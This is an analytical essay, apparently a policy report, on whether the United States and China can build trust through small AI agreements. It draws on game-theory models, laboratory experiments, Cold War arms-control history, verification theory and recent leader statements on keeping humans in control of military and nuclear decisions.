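The range never disappears, which counts against offensive realism, the view that states must always assume the worst about each other. But it becomes very narrow. At a trust level of 0.1, the first agreement has to be worth between a fifth and a quarter of the one that follows. No diplomat can measure the stakes of an AI agreement that precisely, and the two governments would probably disagree about them. The model also assumes that a state's character stays fixed, but a new leader can make an old signal irrelevant.

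### Starting small in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested the model at Purdue University on 321 people, almost all undergraduates. A computer paired them at random and gave each player payoffs that matched the incentives of either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy state. Players knew their own type and the chance that the other was trustworthy, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The first round was worth between a fifth and twice as much as the second. After the first round, players saw what the other had done and earned 50 cents if they guessed the other's type correctly.

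A cooperative move in the first round revealed more about a player when the stakes were higher. When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves. When it was worth twice the second, they made nearly 85%, but many trustworthy players no longer dared to cooperate. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were between these two levels, as Kydd's theory implies.

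Trustworthy pairs failed disappointingly often. Just over 40% of them cooperated in the second round at the best level of stakes, and 54% did so when the stakes and the odds were both favourable. At the lowest odds, between 60% and 80% failed even at intermediate stakes. This contradicts Kydd's claim that low initial trust need not prevent reassurance.

Much of the trouble came from excessive suspicion. Trustworthy players refused to cooperate in the first round 43% of the time when cooperating would have been worthwhile. In one set of games with good odds, cooperating was worth 91 cents on average, compared with 65 cents for refusing. Those who refused also guessed the other player's type correctly less often, 65% of the time compared with 79% for those who cooperated.

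If real governments are this wary, the 90% in the earlier example is too high. If only 57% of trustworthy states took the step, while 30% of untrustworthy ones still did, trust would rise from 0.5 to 0.66, not 0.75. Governments may behave differently from students playing for about a dollar. They have more experience and advice, which could make them more rational, but unlike the students, they have no computer to tell them the odds.

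An earlier experiment was about the cooperative instincts people already have. In *Building rational cooperation*, Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) had 110 students at the University of Wisconsin play 20 two-period games each, always against a new opponent. In each period, a player could "pull" some points towards themselves or "push" three times as many to the other player. The experimenters kept the total stakes constant and varied the share that came in the second period.

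| Share of stakes in second period | Cooperation in first period | Cooperation in second period | Points earned by both players together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 50% | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 60% | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 90% | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

Two players could earn a combined total of between 20 and 60 points. They did best when the second period was worth one and a half to two times as much as the first. Starting very small got most players to cooperate at first, but the cooperation did not last. Across the games with something at stake in both periods, 232 began with mutual cooperation and only 26 ended with it. In 127 of them, neither player cooperated in the second period.

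The design made cooperation difficult because players knew when the game would end and would never meet the same person again. Governments have no known last round and can punish cheating later. Still, the advantage of starting small was modest. Leaving 60% of the stakes for later earned players only about 5% more points than equal stakes, and leaving 90% earned them fewer. When players can set the split themselves, they tend to move towards starting small and gain more from it than when an experimenter imposes it, perhaps because choosing to build up cooperation reveals something about them.

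For AI, the experiments suggest that it matters how much the stakes rise from one agreement to the next. Going straight from a dialogue on terminology to limits on frontier models would resemble the 90% game, in which most players cooperated when the stakes were low and very few did once they rose.

### Osgood's one-sided steps

Kydd and the experimenters study states or players who move at the same time, but the psychologist Charles Osgood wanted one state to go first. He began promoting the idea in the early 1960s under the name "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction", or GRIT. He saw an arms race as a series of one-sided steps that each provoke a slightly more threatening reply, and thought a state could start the same process in reverse.

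Osgood (1983), in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, lists ten rules for doing so. In condensed form, a state should:

- keep enough nuclear and conventional forces throughout to deter an attack
- match the risk of each new step to how well the rival has responded so far
- vary the subject and the region, so that no single position becomes weak
- announce each step in advance as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension
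- invite the rival to respond, without specifying how
- carry out every announced step on schedule, and continue for a considerable time even if the rival does nothing
- choose steps that are easy to understand and to check.

The rival's freedom to choose its response is important to Osgood's plan. He believed that a state's attitude softens most when it reciprocates voluntarily, and that a precise demand would sound like a threat. He also warned against mixing threats with conciliation, because each makes the other less believable. A government that offered AI talks in the same month it announced new chip controls would break this rule.

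A single step under GRIT might be too small a concession to reveal much. A long series should be more informative, because an untrustworthy government would grow less willing to keep making concessions that its rival did not return. But a trustworthy government may also struggle to continue. Osgood admitted that the rule of continuing without reciprocation "raises the hackles of most military men", and voters may dislike it too.

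Another early critic, the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz, sympathised with the aim. But in *Unilateral Initiatives* (1965) he argued that supporters of such steps treated the Cold War as a misunderstanding when it was partly a conflict of national interests. He pointed out that workers in arms factories depended on the Cold War for their jobs, and that competition with the Soviet Union had become part of how American politics worked. Signals cannot reassure a rival about a real conflict of interest, and the same objection applies to AI wherever the United States and China each want a lead that only one of them can have.

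### The exchanges of 1963

The closest thing to a real trial of GRIT began with *Towards a Strategy of Peace* (1963), a speech that President John F. Kennedy gave at American University on June 10, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy asked Americans to reconsider their attitude to the Soviet Union. He announced talks in Moscow on a nuclear test ban and promised that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere.

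According to Osgood, Nikita Khrushchev welcomed the initiative on June 15 and said he had ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The hotline agreement followed on June 20. On July 25 negotiators initialled a treaty banning all but underground tests, and the next day Khrushchev told the American envoy, Averell Harriman, that the speech was the best by any president since Roosevelt, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Over the following months both governments announced cuts in military spending and in the production of nuclear material for weapons, along with small troop withdrawals in Central Europe. They did not negotiate these steps in detail, according to the website Russia Matters.

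Osgood judged the experiment a success because each side answered most of the other's steps with steps of similar importance, and because attitudes grew warmer in both countries, though he offered no measurements of this warming. The pattern of replies fits his theory, but it is harder to say how much either government learned about the other's intentions.

Kennedy gave up little by making his pledge. Neither country had carried out an atmospheric test since the previous year, though Osgood describes the pledge as a decision to stop them, and Kennedy promised only to abstain for as long as others did. Other countries could detect an atmospheric test from far away, so if the Soviet Union had resumed testing, the United States could have done the same soon afterwards. In the terms used above, S was close to P and the pledge required little trust. An untrustworthy government could have made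 the same pledge. Khrushchev probably gave up more with his bomber order, though it was harder to check.

Some of the results were already under way before Kennedy's speech. He announced the Moscow talks in the speech itself, and two governments would need more than ten days to design and agree on an international cable link. The missile crisis had also given both leaders a strong reason to want a change, regardless of what either said in June.

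It is unclear whether Kennedy was following a plan. Matthew Bunn, in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), writes that Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's 1962 book. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, recalled that Kennedy had no further initiatives in mind when he gave the speech. Bundy also said he had not heard of GRIT until much later. His account appears in *Clinton St. Quarterly* (1987), a magazine from Portland, Oregon. Both accounts could be true if Kennedy had read the book but never discussed it with Bundy.

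The same magazine quotes the sociologist Amitai Etzioni on why the exchanges slowed in the autumn. The administration thought public hopes were rising too high, West Germany objected, and an election year was approaching. The Soviet Union had also begun to offer its own initiatives, which Washington had to answer to preserve the good mood. Bunn replies that Etzioni missed further steps under President Lyndon Johnson, so the experiment may have faded more slowly than Etzioni thought. Either way, an opening step that works puts pressure on the government that took it. If the White House proposes a small measure on AI, it should expect Beijing to ask for a larger one and decide beforehand how to answer.

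### Reciprocity among three powers

A single summer can't show whether great powers usually return cooperation. To find out, researchers score many years of government actions on a scale from hostile to friendly, and check whether one country's behaviour helps predict another's. They have to allow for routine, because bureaucracies tend to repeat what they did last month, and two governments that were each carrying on as before could look as if they were responding to each other.

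In *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (1991), Goldstein and Freeman criticised earlier studies for errors of this kind and for paying too little attention to China. In their 1990 book, *Three-Way Street*, they had reported that reciprocity between the United States, the Soviet Union and China was real and worked. Looking at 1948 to 1989, they found that relations among the three improved in a pattern of "two steps forward, one step back".

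This finding is encouraging for anyone who wants Washington to make the first move, and it is one of the few of its kind that include China. It suggests that setbacks are normal and don't have to end the process. It is less helpful on trust, because a government may return a favour to avoid losing future ones, without changing its mind about what the other side wants. The data also cover all of diplomacy, and cooperation on trade or travel doesn't guarantee cooperation on a technology that both sides consider vital to their security.

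### What easy steps can do without proving good intent

Supporters of easy steps can fairly reply that cooperation doesn't depend only on trust. Whether a state cooperates depends on how much it stands to lose as well as how likely it thinks the loss is. In the first example, changing S from −5 to 0 lowered the trust required from 0.86 to 0.5 without changing anyone's opinion of the rival. Joint technical work could have the same effect. If American and Chinese engineers found a reliable way to check how a data centre was using its chips, each government would notice cheating sooner and lose less from it. They could develop the method without trusting each other any more than they do now.

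Rivals can also build working contacts without proof of good intent, as the American and Soviet navies did at their yearly meetings. They can act faster on a political opening if the rules and offices already exist. An AI incident channel that had handled only routine messages for years would at least have trained staff and an agreed vocabulary when a serious incident happened.

Talks can reveal what a rival fears, even if they don't reveal whether it is trustworthy. Frightened states refuse to cooperate, as nearly half of the trustworthy players at Purdue did, and their outward reasons are much the same as those of hostile states. If American officials learned that China had turned down a safety exercise because it feared exposing its models' weaknesses, they could propose a version that kept those weaknesses hidden. If China refused that too, its refusal would be stronger evidence of hostility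 than the first.

These benefits don't justify treating easy cooperation as evidence of good intent. In Kydd's model, an untrustworthy state cooperates in the first rounds, when little is at stake, so that it can exploit its rival later. A government that took several years of polite meetings as proof of China's or America's good intentions could agree to something dangerous too confidently.

The best steps would be a small burden for a trustworthy state and a large one for an untrustworthy state. Inspection can work this way, since a state that is keeping its promises has no violation to hide. But it may have other secrets, and an inspector who can confirm that a company is not training a forbidden model may also learn how it trains the permitted ones. How much an honest state would have to reveal differs greatly between areas of AI.

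## What makes an area of technology more or less contested

Whether an area of AI is contested sounds like one question, but it is at least five. An area is less contested when:

- the harm that cooperation would prevent threatens both sides
- cooperating gives neither side much of an advantage over the other
- each side can see the other break an agreement, or would lose little if it did
- checking compliance exposes few secrets
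- neither government is holding the matter back as a bargaining chip in another dispute.

An area can pass some of these tests and fail others. In the late 1970s both superpowers recognised that a race to build anti-satellite weapons could make war more likely, so both had reason to stop it. But *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it. The two sides never found a way to verify a ban.

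Battleships were central to naval power between the world wars, so any limit on them affected who was ahead, but they took years to build and could not be hidden. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use this to explain why the great powers limited large warships in 1922 without any inspections. Armies were harder to limit because of what inspections would have exposed. Allied inspectors had shown in defeated Germany that they could check limits on land forces, but Britain refused inspections of its own forces because they would have revealed how far its stocks had fallen, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

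Some areas of AI are also contested in some ways but not in others. Criminals could use open-weight models against the United States or China, but a limit on releasing them would mainly hurt Chinese developers, who favour open release. A shared list of AI terms would expose no secrets and give neither country a lead, but work on it could still stall for years if one government refused to discuss it until the other gave way on chip exports.

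### Enough transparency, but not too much

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman argue that the real obstacle is that inspectors checking for cheating would also learn other things about a state. They think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete because a state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors in.

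Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. Suppose that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period with probability q. If it succeeds, everyone finds out about the new weapon. If it doesn't, the watching state still detects the programme with probability d. The chance that cheating comes to light is therefore q + d(1 − q). Let V be the most that the agreement can offer the state for complying, c the cost of the programme, and G the value of having the weapon compared with suffering the punishment for cheating. With the future values discounted to the present, the state has no reason to cheat if:

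[q + d(1 − q)]V ≥ qG − c

For example, if V = 5, G = 30, c = 0.5 and q = 0.10, the watching state must be able to detect a programme 44% of the time. If the programme is a little faster, with q = 0.15, the figure rises to 76%. A technology that a state can quickly turn into a weapon therefore needs much closer monitoring.

The agreement must also be safe for the state that lets the inspectors in. If inspectors learn where to strike or how to build a countermeasure, their government may gain more by using that knowledge than by keeping its word. Deterring cheating requires a minimum level of openness, and no agreement is possible if that minimum is more than the inspected state can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

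One consequence is that if inspectors learned only whether a state was complying, two states could always reach some agreement by relying on good monitoring instead of trust, no matter how hostile they were or how tempting the weapon was.

In practice, inspectors learn much more than whether a state is complying. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but the United States could not confirm this without searching Saddam Hussein's palaces and questioning the Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspectors mostly at sites that mattered for Saddam's safety. Senior American officials took this as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

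Careful design can ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. American negotiators later asked for access to a single production site. They also devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership decided that its generals were protecting their own reputations more than real military secrets. The two governments signed the treaty in 1987.

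Coe and Vaynman suggest two other remedies. A neutral inspector could report only whether a state was complying, although Iraq shows how a rival might infiltrate such a body. Better satellites and sensors could make inspections unnecessary.

The arms races they study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off clearly mattered in all of them, but it may not always have decided the outcome. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that political upheaval in a rival state makes them more likely. A government that was sure its rival would cheat becomes less sure, and may then risk an agreement with strict monitoring. An area could therefore become less contested without any change in the technology.

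### Telling military from civilian uses

Vaynman and Volpe use two measures to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Having both military and civilian uses explains little by itself, because almost every technology has both.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military use of a technology from its civilian use. It is high when the military and civilian versions look different, are developed and deployed differently, and take a long time to convert from one to the other. If it is low, a state can cheat by passing off military work as civilian, so its rival will want closer inspections.

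Integration is how widely a state's armed forces and its civilian economy use a technology. Cheap technologies with many uses are highly integrated. High integration makes inspections riskier for the inspected country. An inspector who visits a civilian drone factory to look for armed drones may also learn trade secrets and how the country makes its other military drones.

| | Easy to tell military from civilian use | Hard to tell military from civilian use |
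|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects, because states need little monitoring and can afford it. Example: long-range missiles since 1970 | States need intrusive inspections and can usually accept them. Example: nuclear technology |
| **Many uses** | States avoid or restrict inspections and rely largely on watching from outside. Example: warships | A "dead zone", because states need intrusive inspections and can't afford them. Example: cyber weapons |

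To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe tried to cover every technology that modern states have used as a weapon or as a platform for weapons. They compiled the list from earlier studies and checked it against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010, which gave them 24 technologies. They traced the history of each one, scored it high or low on the two measures, and looked at whether states had tried to limit it and what obstacles they met. They scored military and civilian integration separately because the two can differ. Armies use artillery widely, for instance, but it has few civilian uses beyond avalanche control. Five technologies changed category over time, so there are 29 cases in total.

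The most informative technologies are those that became more or less contested over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles. Because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Better satellites helped, but American intelligence reports from the time also describe missiles and space rockets becoming easier to tell apart.

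Satellites became more contested over time. In the 1960s their purposes were easy to identify, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. Later spacecraft could do much more, and the American and Soviet militaries came to depend on them. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In the first, Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspecting spacecraft could reveal so much that it would create "an unacceptable risk".

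Nuclear technology has few uses, but its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 needed inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe think countries accepted them because a visit to a reactor reveals little about tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal nuclear know-how, but they raised no wider military objection.

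The largest group, with sixteen cases, consists of technologies that are easy to recognise and widely used, such as aircraft, artillery and machine guns. All of them were subject to some agreement, although in three cases the victors of a war imposed it on the losers. Any inspections that states allowed were narrow. Under the Korean armistice, for example, inspectors could count weapons only at certain ports of entry. Of the five cases in the dead zone, only biological weapons led to an agreement, and it had no inspectors.

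Vaynman and Volpe count 23 cases as strong support for their theory. They rate biological weapons since 1953 as moderate support, because the theory implies there should have been no agreement. Five cases are neutral: the three imposed agreements, early firearms, and hypersonic vehicles, which countries had other reasons not to limit.

No case counts against the theory, but the scoring is generous. The failed missile talks of 1964 and the successful nuclear treaty of 1968 both count as strong support for the same hypothesis, because the theory predicts the main obstacle, not whether negotiators overcome it. Motor vehicles count as strong support for the dead zone even though the data set records no serious attempt to limit them. The theory is probably more useful for identifying the problem negotiators will face than for predicting whether they will succeed.

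### Why "AI" has no single answer

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. A military AI system will probably look much like a civilian one from outside, so a rival would need access to its inner workings to tell the two apart. States will refuse that access because AI is becoming part of so many other systems. They recommend managing behaviour instead of limiting capabilities, since a state can observe its rival's actions without inspecting its systems. However, the state would learn of a violation only after the damage was done.

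This forecast is about limits on military AI as a whole. But AI covers several quite different technologies, and they are not all equally contested.

| | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely do people use it? | Consequence for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software in nuclear command | They know it is military but can't see what it does | Very narrowly | A promise about behaviour is more realistic than inspection |
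| Large training clusters | They can find the buildings but not see the purpose of the computing | Widely | Counting sites is much easier than checking what they train |
| Military drones | Often for large armed drones, rarely for small ones | Widely | Rules about where drones go are easier to check than rules about their software |
| Downloadable models | No | Very widely | Inspectors would expose few secrets, but nobody can check what every user does |

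The theory does not fit nuclear command software well. It implies that inspecting this software should be fairly safe because the software has one narrow use, yet few governments have a more sensitive secret. Integration measures how many other things an inspector might see, but it is only a weak guide to how much each of them matters.

The evidence on training clusters is only indirect. In an online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. But they left both out of the data set because neither is itself a weapon and states have had little to gain from limiting them. That could change if governments came to see large training runs as dangerous. Researchers are also working on ways to monitor computing without exposing a developer's methods.

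Vaynman and Volpe code drones as entering the "dead zone" in about 2006, when the spread of cheap commercial models made arms control unlikely. AI adds another difficulty, because two physically identical drones can differ in whether they choose their own targets. A rival can still see a drone cross an agreed line, whether a person or software is flying it.

Secrecy is hardly an obstacle with downloadable models, because American and Chinese researchers can test the same open-weight model without asking each other for anything. But a limit on using such a model would be nearly impossible to enforce.

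### Who gains more

An agreement can be safe and easy to verify and still fail because one side gains more from it. Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) made this argument against scholars who thought international institutions could help rivals cooperate. In the realist view Grieco defended, no world government protects states from one another, so each must worry that a partner's gains will make that partner a stronger enemy later.

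A simple formula for the concern is u = a − k(b − a), where u is the value a state places on cooperating, a is its own gain, b is its rival's gain and k is how much it minds the gap. Suppose the United States would gain 3 from a joint safety project and China would gain 5. The United States values the project at 3 if k is 0 and at 1 if k is 1. If k is 2, the value is −1 and the United States refuses, even though both countries would gain from the project.

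Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that concern over relative gains can prevent cooperation between two competitors, but finds that the problem shrinks quickly as the number of competitors grows. If the United States gained 3 and one of its ten equal rivals gained 5 while the others gained nothing, the average rival would gain 0.5, less than the United States. This does little to ease the problem in AI, where only two countries are close to the frontier. Critics have also shown that, on other assumptions, relative gains can still prevent cooperation among many states.

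Snidal's other finding, which is more useful here, is that relative gains matter much less when the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Agreeing on a radio frequency or a list of definitions is not a prisoner's dilemma, because neither side benefits from using a different one. Many of the smallest proposals for AI are of this kind.

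*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell 1991) traces the concern to the constraints states face, not to their preferences. On this account, k should be higher the more easily a rival could turn its gain into a threat, rather than being a fixed trait of American or Chinese leaders. China could do little harm with a better hotline to Washington, but more with safety research that also improved its weapons. Even two governments that distrust each other deeply should therefore find some areas of AI much less contested than others.

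### What the two countries have written about AI

Governments publish their concerns about AI but rarely say what they would concede. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for shared concerns in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, collected in April 2024. The documents included laws, standards, company white papers and technical reports on models. Researchers read them line by line in the original languages and labelled 430 passages by risk or governance method. Two of them then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each topic, and resolved their differences by discussion.

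| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users lack information about a system; systems are unreliable | Using AI to improve safety; bringing together companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failures in unusual conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; deliberate attempts to make a model fail |
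| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

The strong overlaps are mostly in matters that each country can handle alone, such as making companies tell customers how a chatbot works. Agreement is weaker on dangerous capabilities, where cooperation might prevent a disaster. American documents addressed how much AI would add to a person's ability to make a biological or chemical weapon. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models on hazardous chemicals, but as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. A Chinese safety standard mentioned AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons in early 2024, but a later draft dropped the reference.

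The two sets of documents also come from different kinds of sources. Executive-branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which the Trump administration has since rescinded. Companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese passages, so the comparison is partly between the Biden White House and firms such as Alibaba and Tencent. Siddiqui and colleagues expect some American interests, such as helping to set international standards, to outlast the order.

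They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. Joint statements can sound more alarmed than domestic ones. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes a joint statement that warns of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity". That statement came from an unofficial dialogue between scientists, which bound no government.

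A shared worry satisfies only one of the five tests and does not always bring rivals together. Documents from both countries call for protecting a model's trained parameters from theft. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that the governments discuss how to keep the parameters from criminals and other non-state hackers, whom both have reason to fear. But each government also has reason to fear theft by the other, so the same worry could stop them from telling each other how they protect their models.

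## Human control of nuclear and other military decisions

Advocates of starting small often name nuclear command as the first area of AI where the United States and China could cooperate. Nuclear command is the people, procedures and equipment a government uses to learn of an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the order. It is also one of the few areas where the two governments have already published almost the same sentence.

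### Why nuclear command comes first

An accidental nuclear war would devastate both countries, no matter whose computer caused it. Warning systems have given false alarms before. In June 1980, a faulty chip made American displays show Soviet missiles that did not exist, and bomber crews started their engines before officers found the mistake.

A government also gives up little by keeping the final decision with humans. Few leaders would want a machine to start a nuclear war without their approval. Automating the decision might save a few minutes, but that matters less to a country whose submarines would survive a first strike and could retaliate later.

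A government that expects a first strike to kill its leaders still has some reason to automate its retaliation, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this purpose in the 1980s. By most accounts, if sensors detected nuclear explosions and the system lost contact with Moscow, Perimeter would pass launch authority to a few officers in a bunker, so a launch still required people. The temptation to automate is probably strongest for the side that feels more vulnerable. Between the United States and China, that is more likely to be China, which has far fewer warheads.

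Using AI in nuclear command endangers both countries and gives either one little advantage, so it is less contested than most military uses of AI. But for now, the two countries can only exchange promises about it.

### What Biden and Xi agreed in Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on November 16, 2024, and each government published its own summary of the meeting. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use ...". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) has the same wording, except that the leaders "stressed" the need.

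The American readout has a second sentence, on developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", which the Chinese readout leaves out. But a few hours later a Chinese spokesperson released a longer account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024), which includes a very similar sentence, so both governments had put both points on record by the end of the day.

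The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons covers only the decision to use them. It doesn't mention AI, although both readouts place it in a passage about AI. A government could keep to it and still let AI systems watch for launches, judge whether a warning is real, choose targets, and recommend a response to the president. The United States had already made a broader commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" would cover at least some early-warning work, and the Lima sentence has no equivalent.

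Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the thinking to reporters: "You need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there" (The White House, *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He did not believe anyone was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons, but he described a longer-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field.

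One reporter said China had recently refused to sign a text from a summit in Seoul which, as the reporter described it, ruled out AI in nuclear launches, and asked whether Beijing had changed its position. Sullivan replied only that the two countries now had an agreement they had not had a year earlier. Another reporter asked if he had any assurance that Donald Trump, who had just won the election, would carry it out. "No, obviously not," he said. VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024) reported that it was unclear whether further talks or action would follow.

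Sullivan's remark that no handover was imminent also limits what can be inferred from the agreement. If neither government planned to automate the decision, both could accept the sentence whatever else they intended, so neither learned much about the other. The Americans did learn that China would accept the principle in a statement with them after declining to sign the text in Seoul.

### What Trump and Xi are said to have agreed in Shenzhen

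Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed on a wider principle: "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI.) He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Bessent speaks for the administration on this because he leads its relations with China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He counted the agreement among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

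VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contains the understanding. Bessent's phrases for it also differ in scope. "Any military decisions" would include a drone's choice of target, while "major military actions" could exclude almost everything that happens after a war has begun. He did not define "major" or say what counts as human involvement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that, more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

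The official Chinese account is narrower still. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, Yang and Wang (2026) write that Xi said the two countries should communicate more, guard against the security risks of AI and make sure that it always stays under human control. The report does not mention military decisions. It presents the remark as Xi's own view, not as something the two men agreed, in a passage that also covers Taiwan, trade and illegal drugs. The joint result it describes is a plan to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. According to the report, Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as fields for more cooperation.

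Xi had already said almost the same thing about human control at the White House two months earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). Hours before that meeting, Trump had written online that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

The two accounts of Shenzhen don't contradict each other, since human control of AI would include control in war. Perhaps Trump raised the military point and Xi agreed in general terms. But China has published nothing from Shenzhen about military decisions that anyone could later quote back to it. The Lima statement was narrower but is much better documented, because each government published the key sentence itself.

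Bessent also told CNBC that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). In the same interview, he said that the United States must stay ahead in AI and defended the chip restrictions his government had tightened that week. He was in effect claiming that human control is uncontested even though AI more broadly is not. Whether that is true depends on what human control requires in practice.

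### An officer with three minutes

"Human control" can refer to several different arrangements. In the strictest, which specialists call having a human "in the loop", a machine cannot act until a person approves. In a looser one, the machine acts by itself but a person can stop it. *Машинальный ответ*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that in weapons diplomacy the term usually means an operator's ability to intervene when a system selects and strikes a target. In 2019 governments agreed on an even weaker principle, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. A commander could satisfy this principle by accepting the blame afterwards.

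If an AI system reports that an attack has begun and recommends a response, an officer on night duty might have three minutes to accept or reject the recommendation. This formally counts as the strict kind of human control, but it may not prevent many mistakes.

A promise of human control is equally true whether the officer catches most of the system's false alarms or few of them. An officer who rejects nine out of ten false alarms lets one in ten through. If the same officer is tired, rushed and used to the system being right, and rejects only one in ten, then nine in ten get through.

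Making the system more accurate helps less than one might expect, because real attacks are rare. Suppose a system never misses an attack and gives only one false alarm a century on average, and that real attacks are equally rare. Half of its alarms would still be false. An officer who had worked with the system for ten years and never seen an error would find it hard to believe that the next alarm had only an even chance of being real.

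In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He correctly reported a false alarm because he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles, he did not fully trust the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches.

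During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery misidentified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to decide. They trusted the system and fired, killing both airmen.

Two cases can't show how often people overrule machines, but they suggest that people are more likely to do so when they have other evidence to compare with the machine's output and a reason to doubt it. Petrov had both, while the Patriot crew had very little of either. A modern AI system could make the officer's job harder, since it would usually be right and could give fluent reasons for its advice when it was wrong.

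Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on what machines recommend. He also complained that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or escalate a war. American and Chinese experts could write such scenarios together without revealing anything about their own systems.

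The Pentagon struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war there, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on a *Guardian* article. That averages about one target every 86 seconds. Commanders can approve targets days in advance, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each one. Still, the faster AI systems propose targets, the more people an army needs to examine them properly.

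A more useful agreement than the Lima statement would describe the conditions under which people decide. It might set a minimum time for the decision and require both a second source of warning that doesn't depend on the AI and drills in which the AI is set up to give bad advice. It might also protect officers who reject advice that turns out to be good. Each government could adopt such rules without showing the other its software.

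### What an unverifiable promise is worth

Neither government could check whether the other was keeping even the simple version of the promise. No nuclear power is likely to open its command software to inspectors, and inspectors could not stop the host from changing the software after they left. Even full access might not be enough, because an officer who approves every recommendation without thinking looks the same from outside as one who considers each carefully and agrees.

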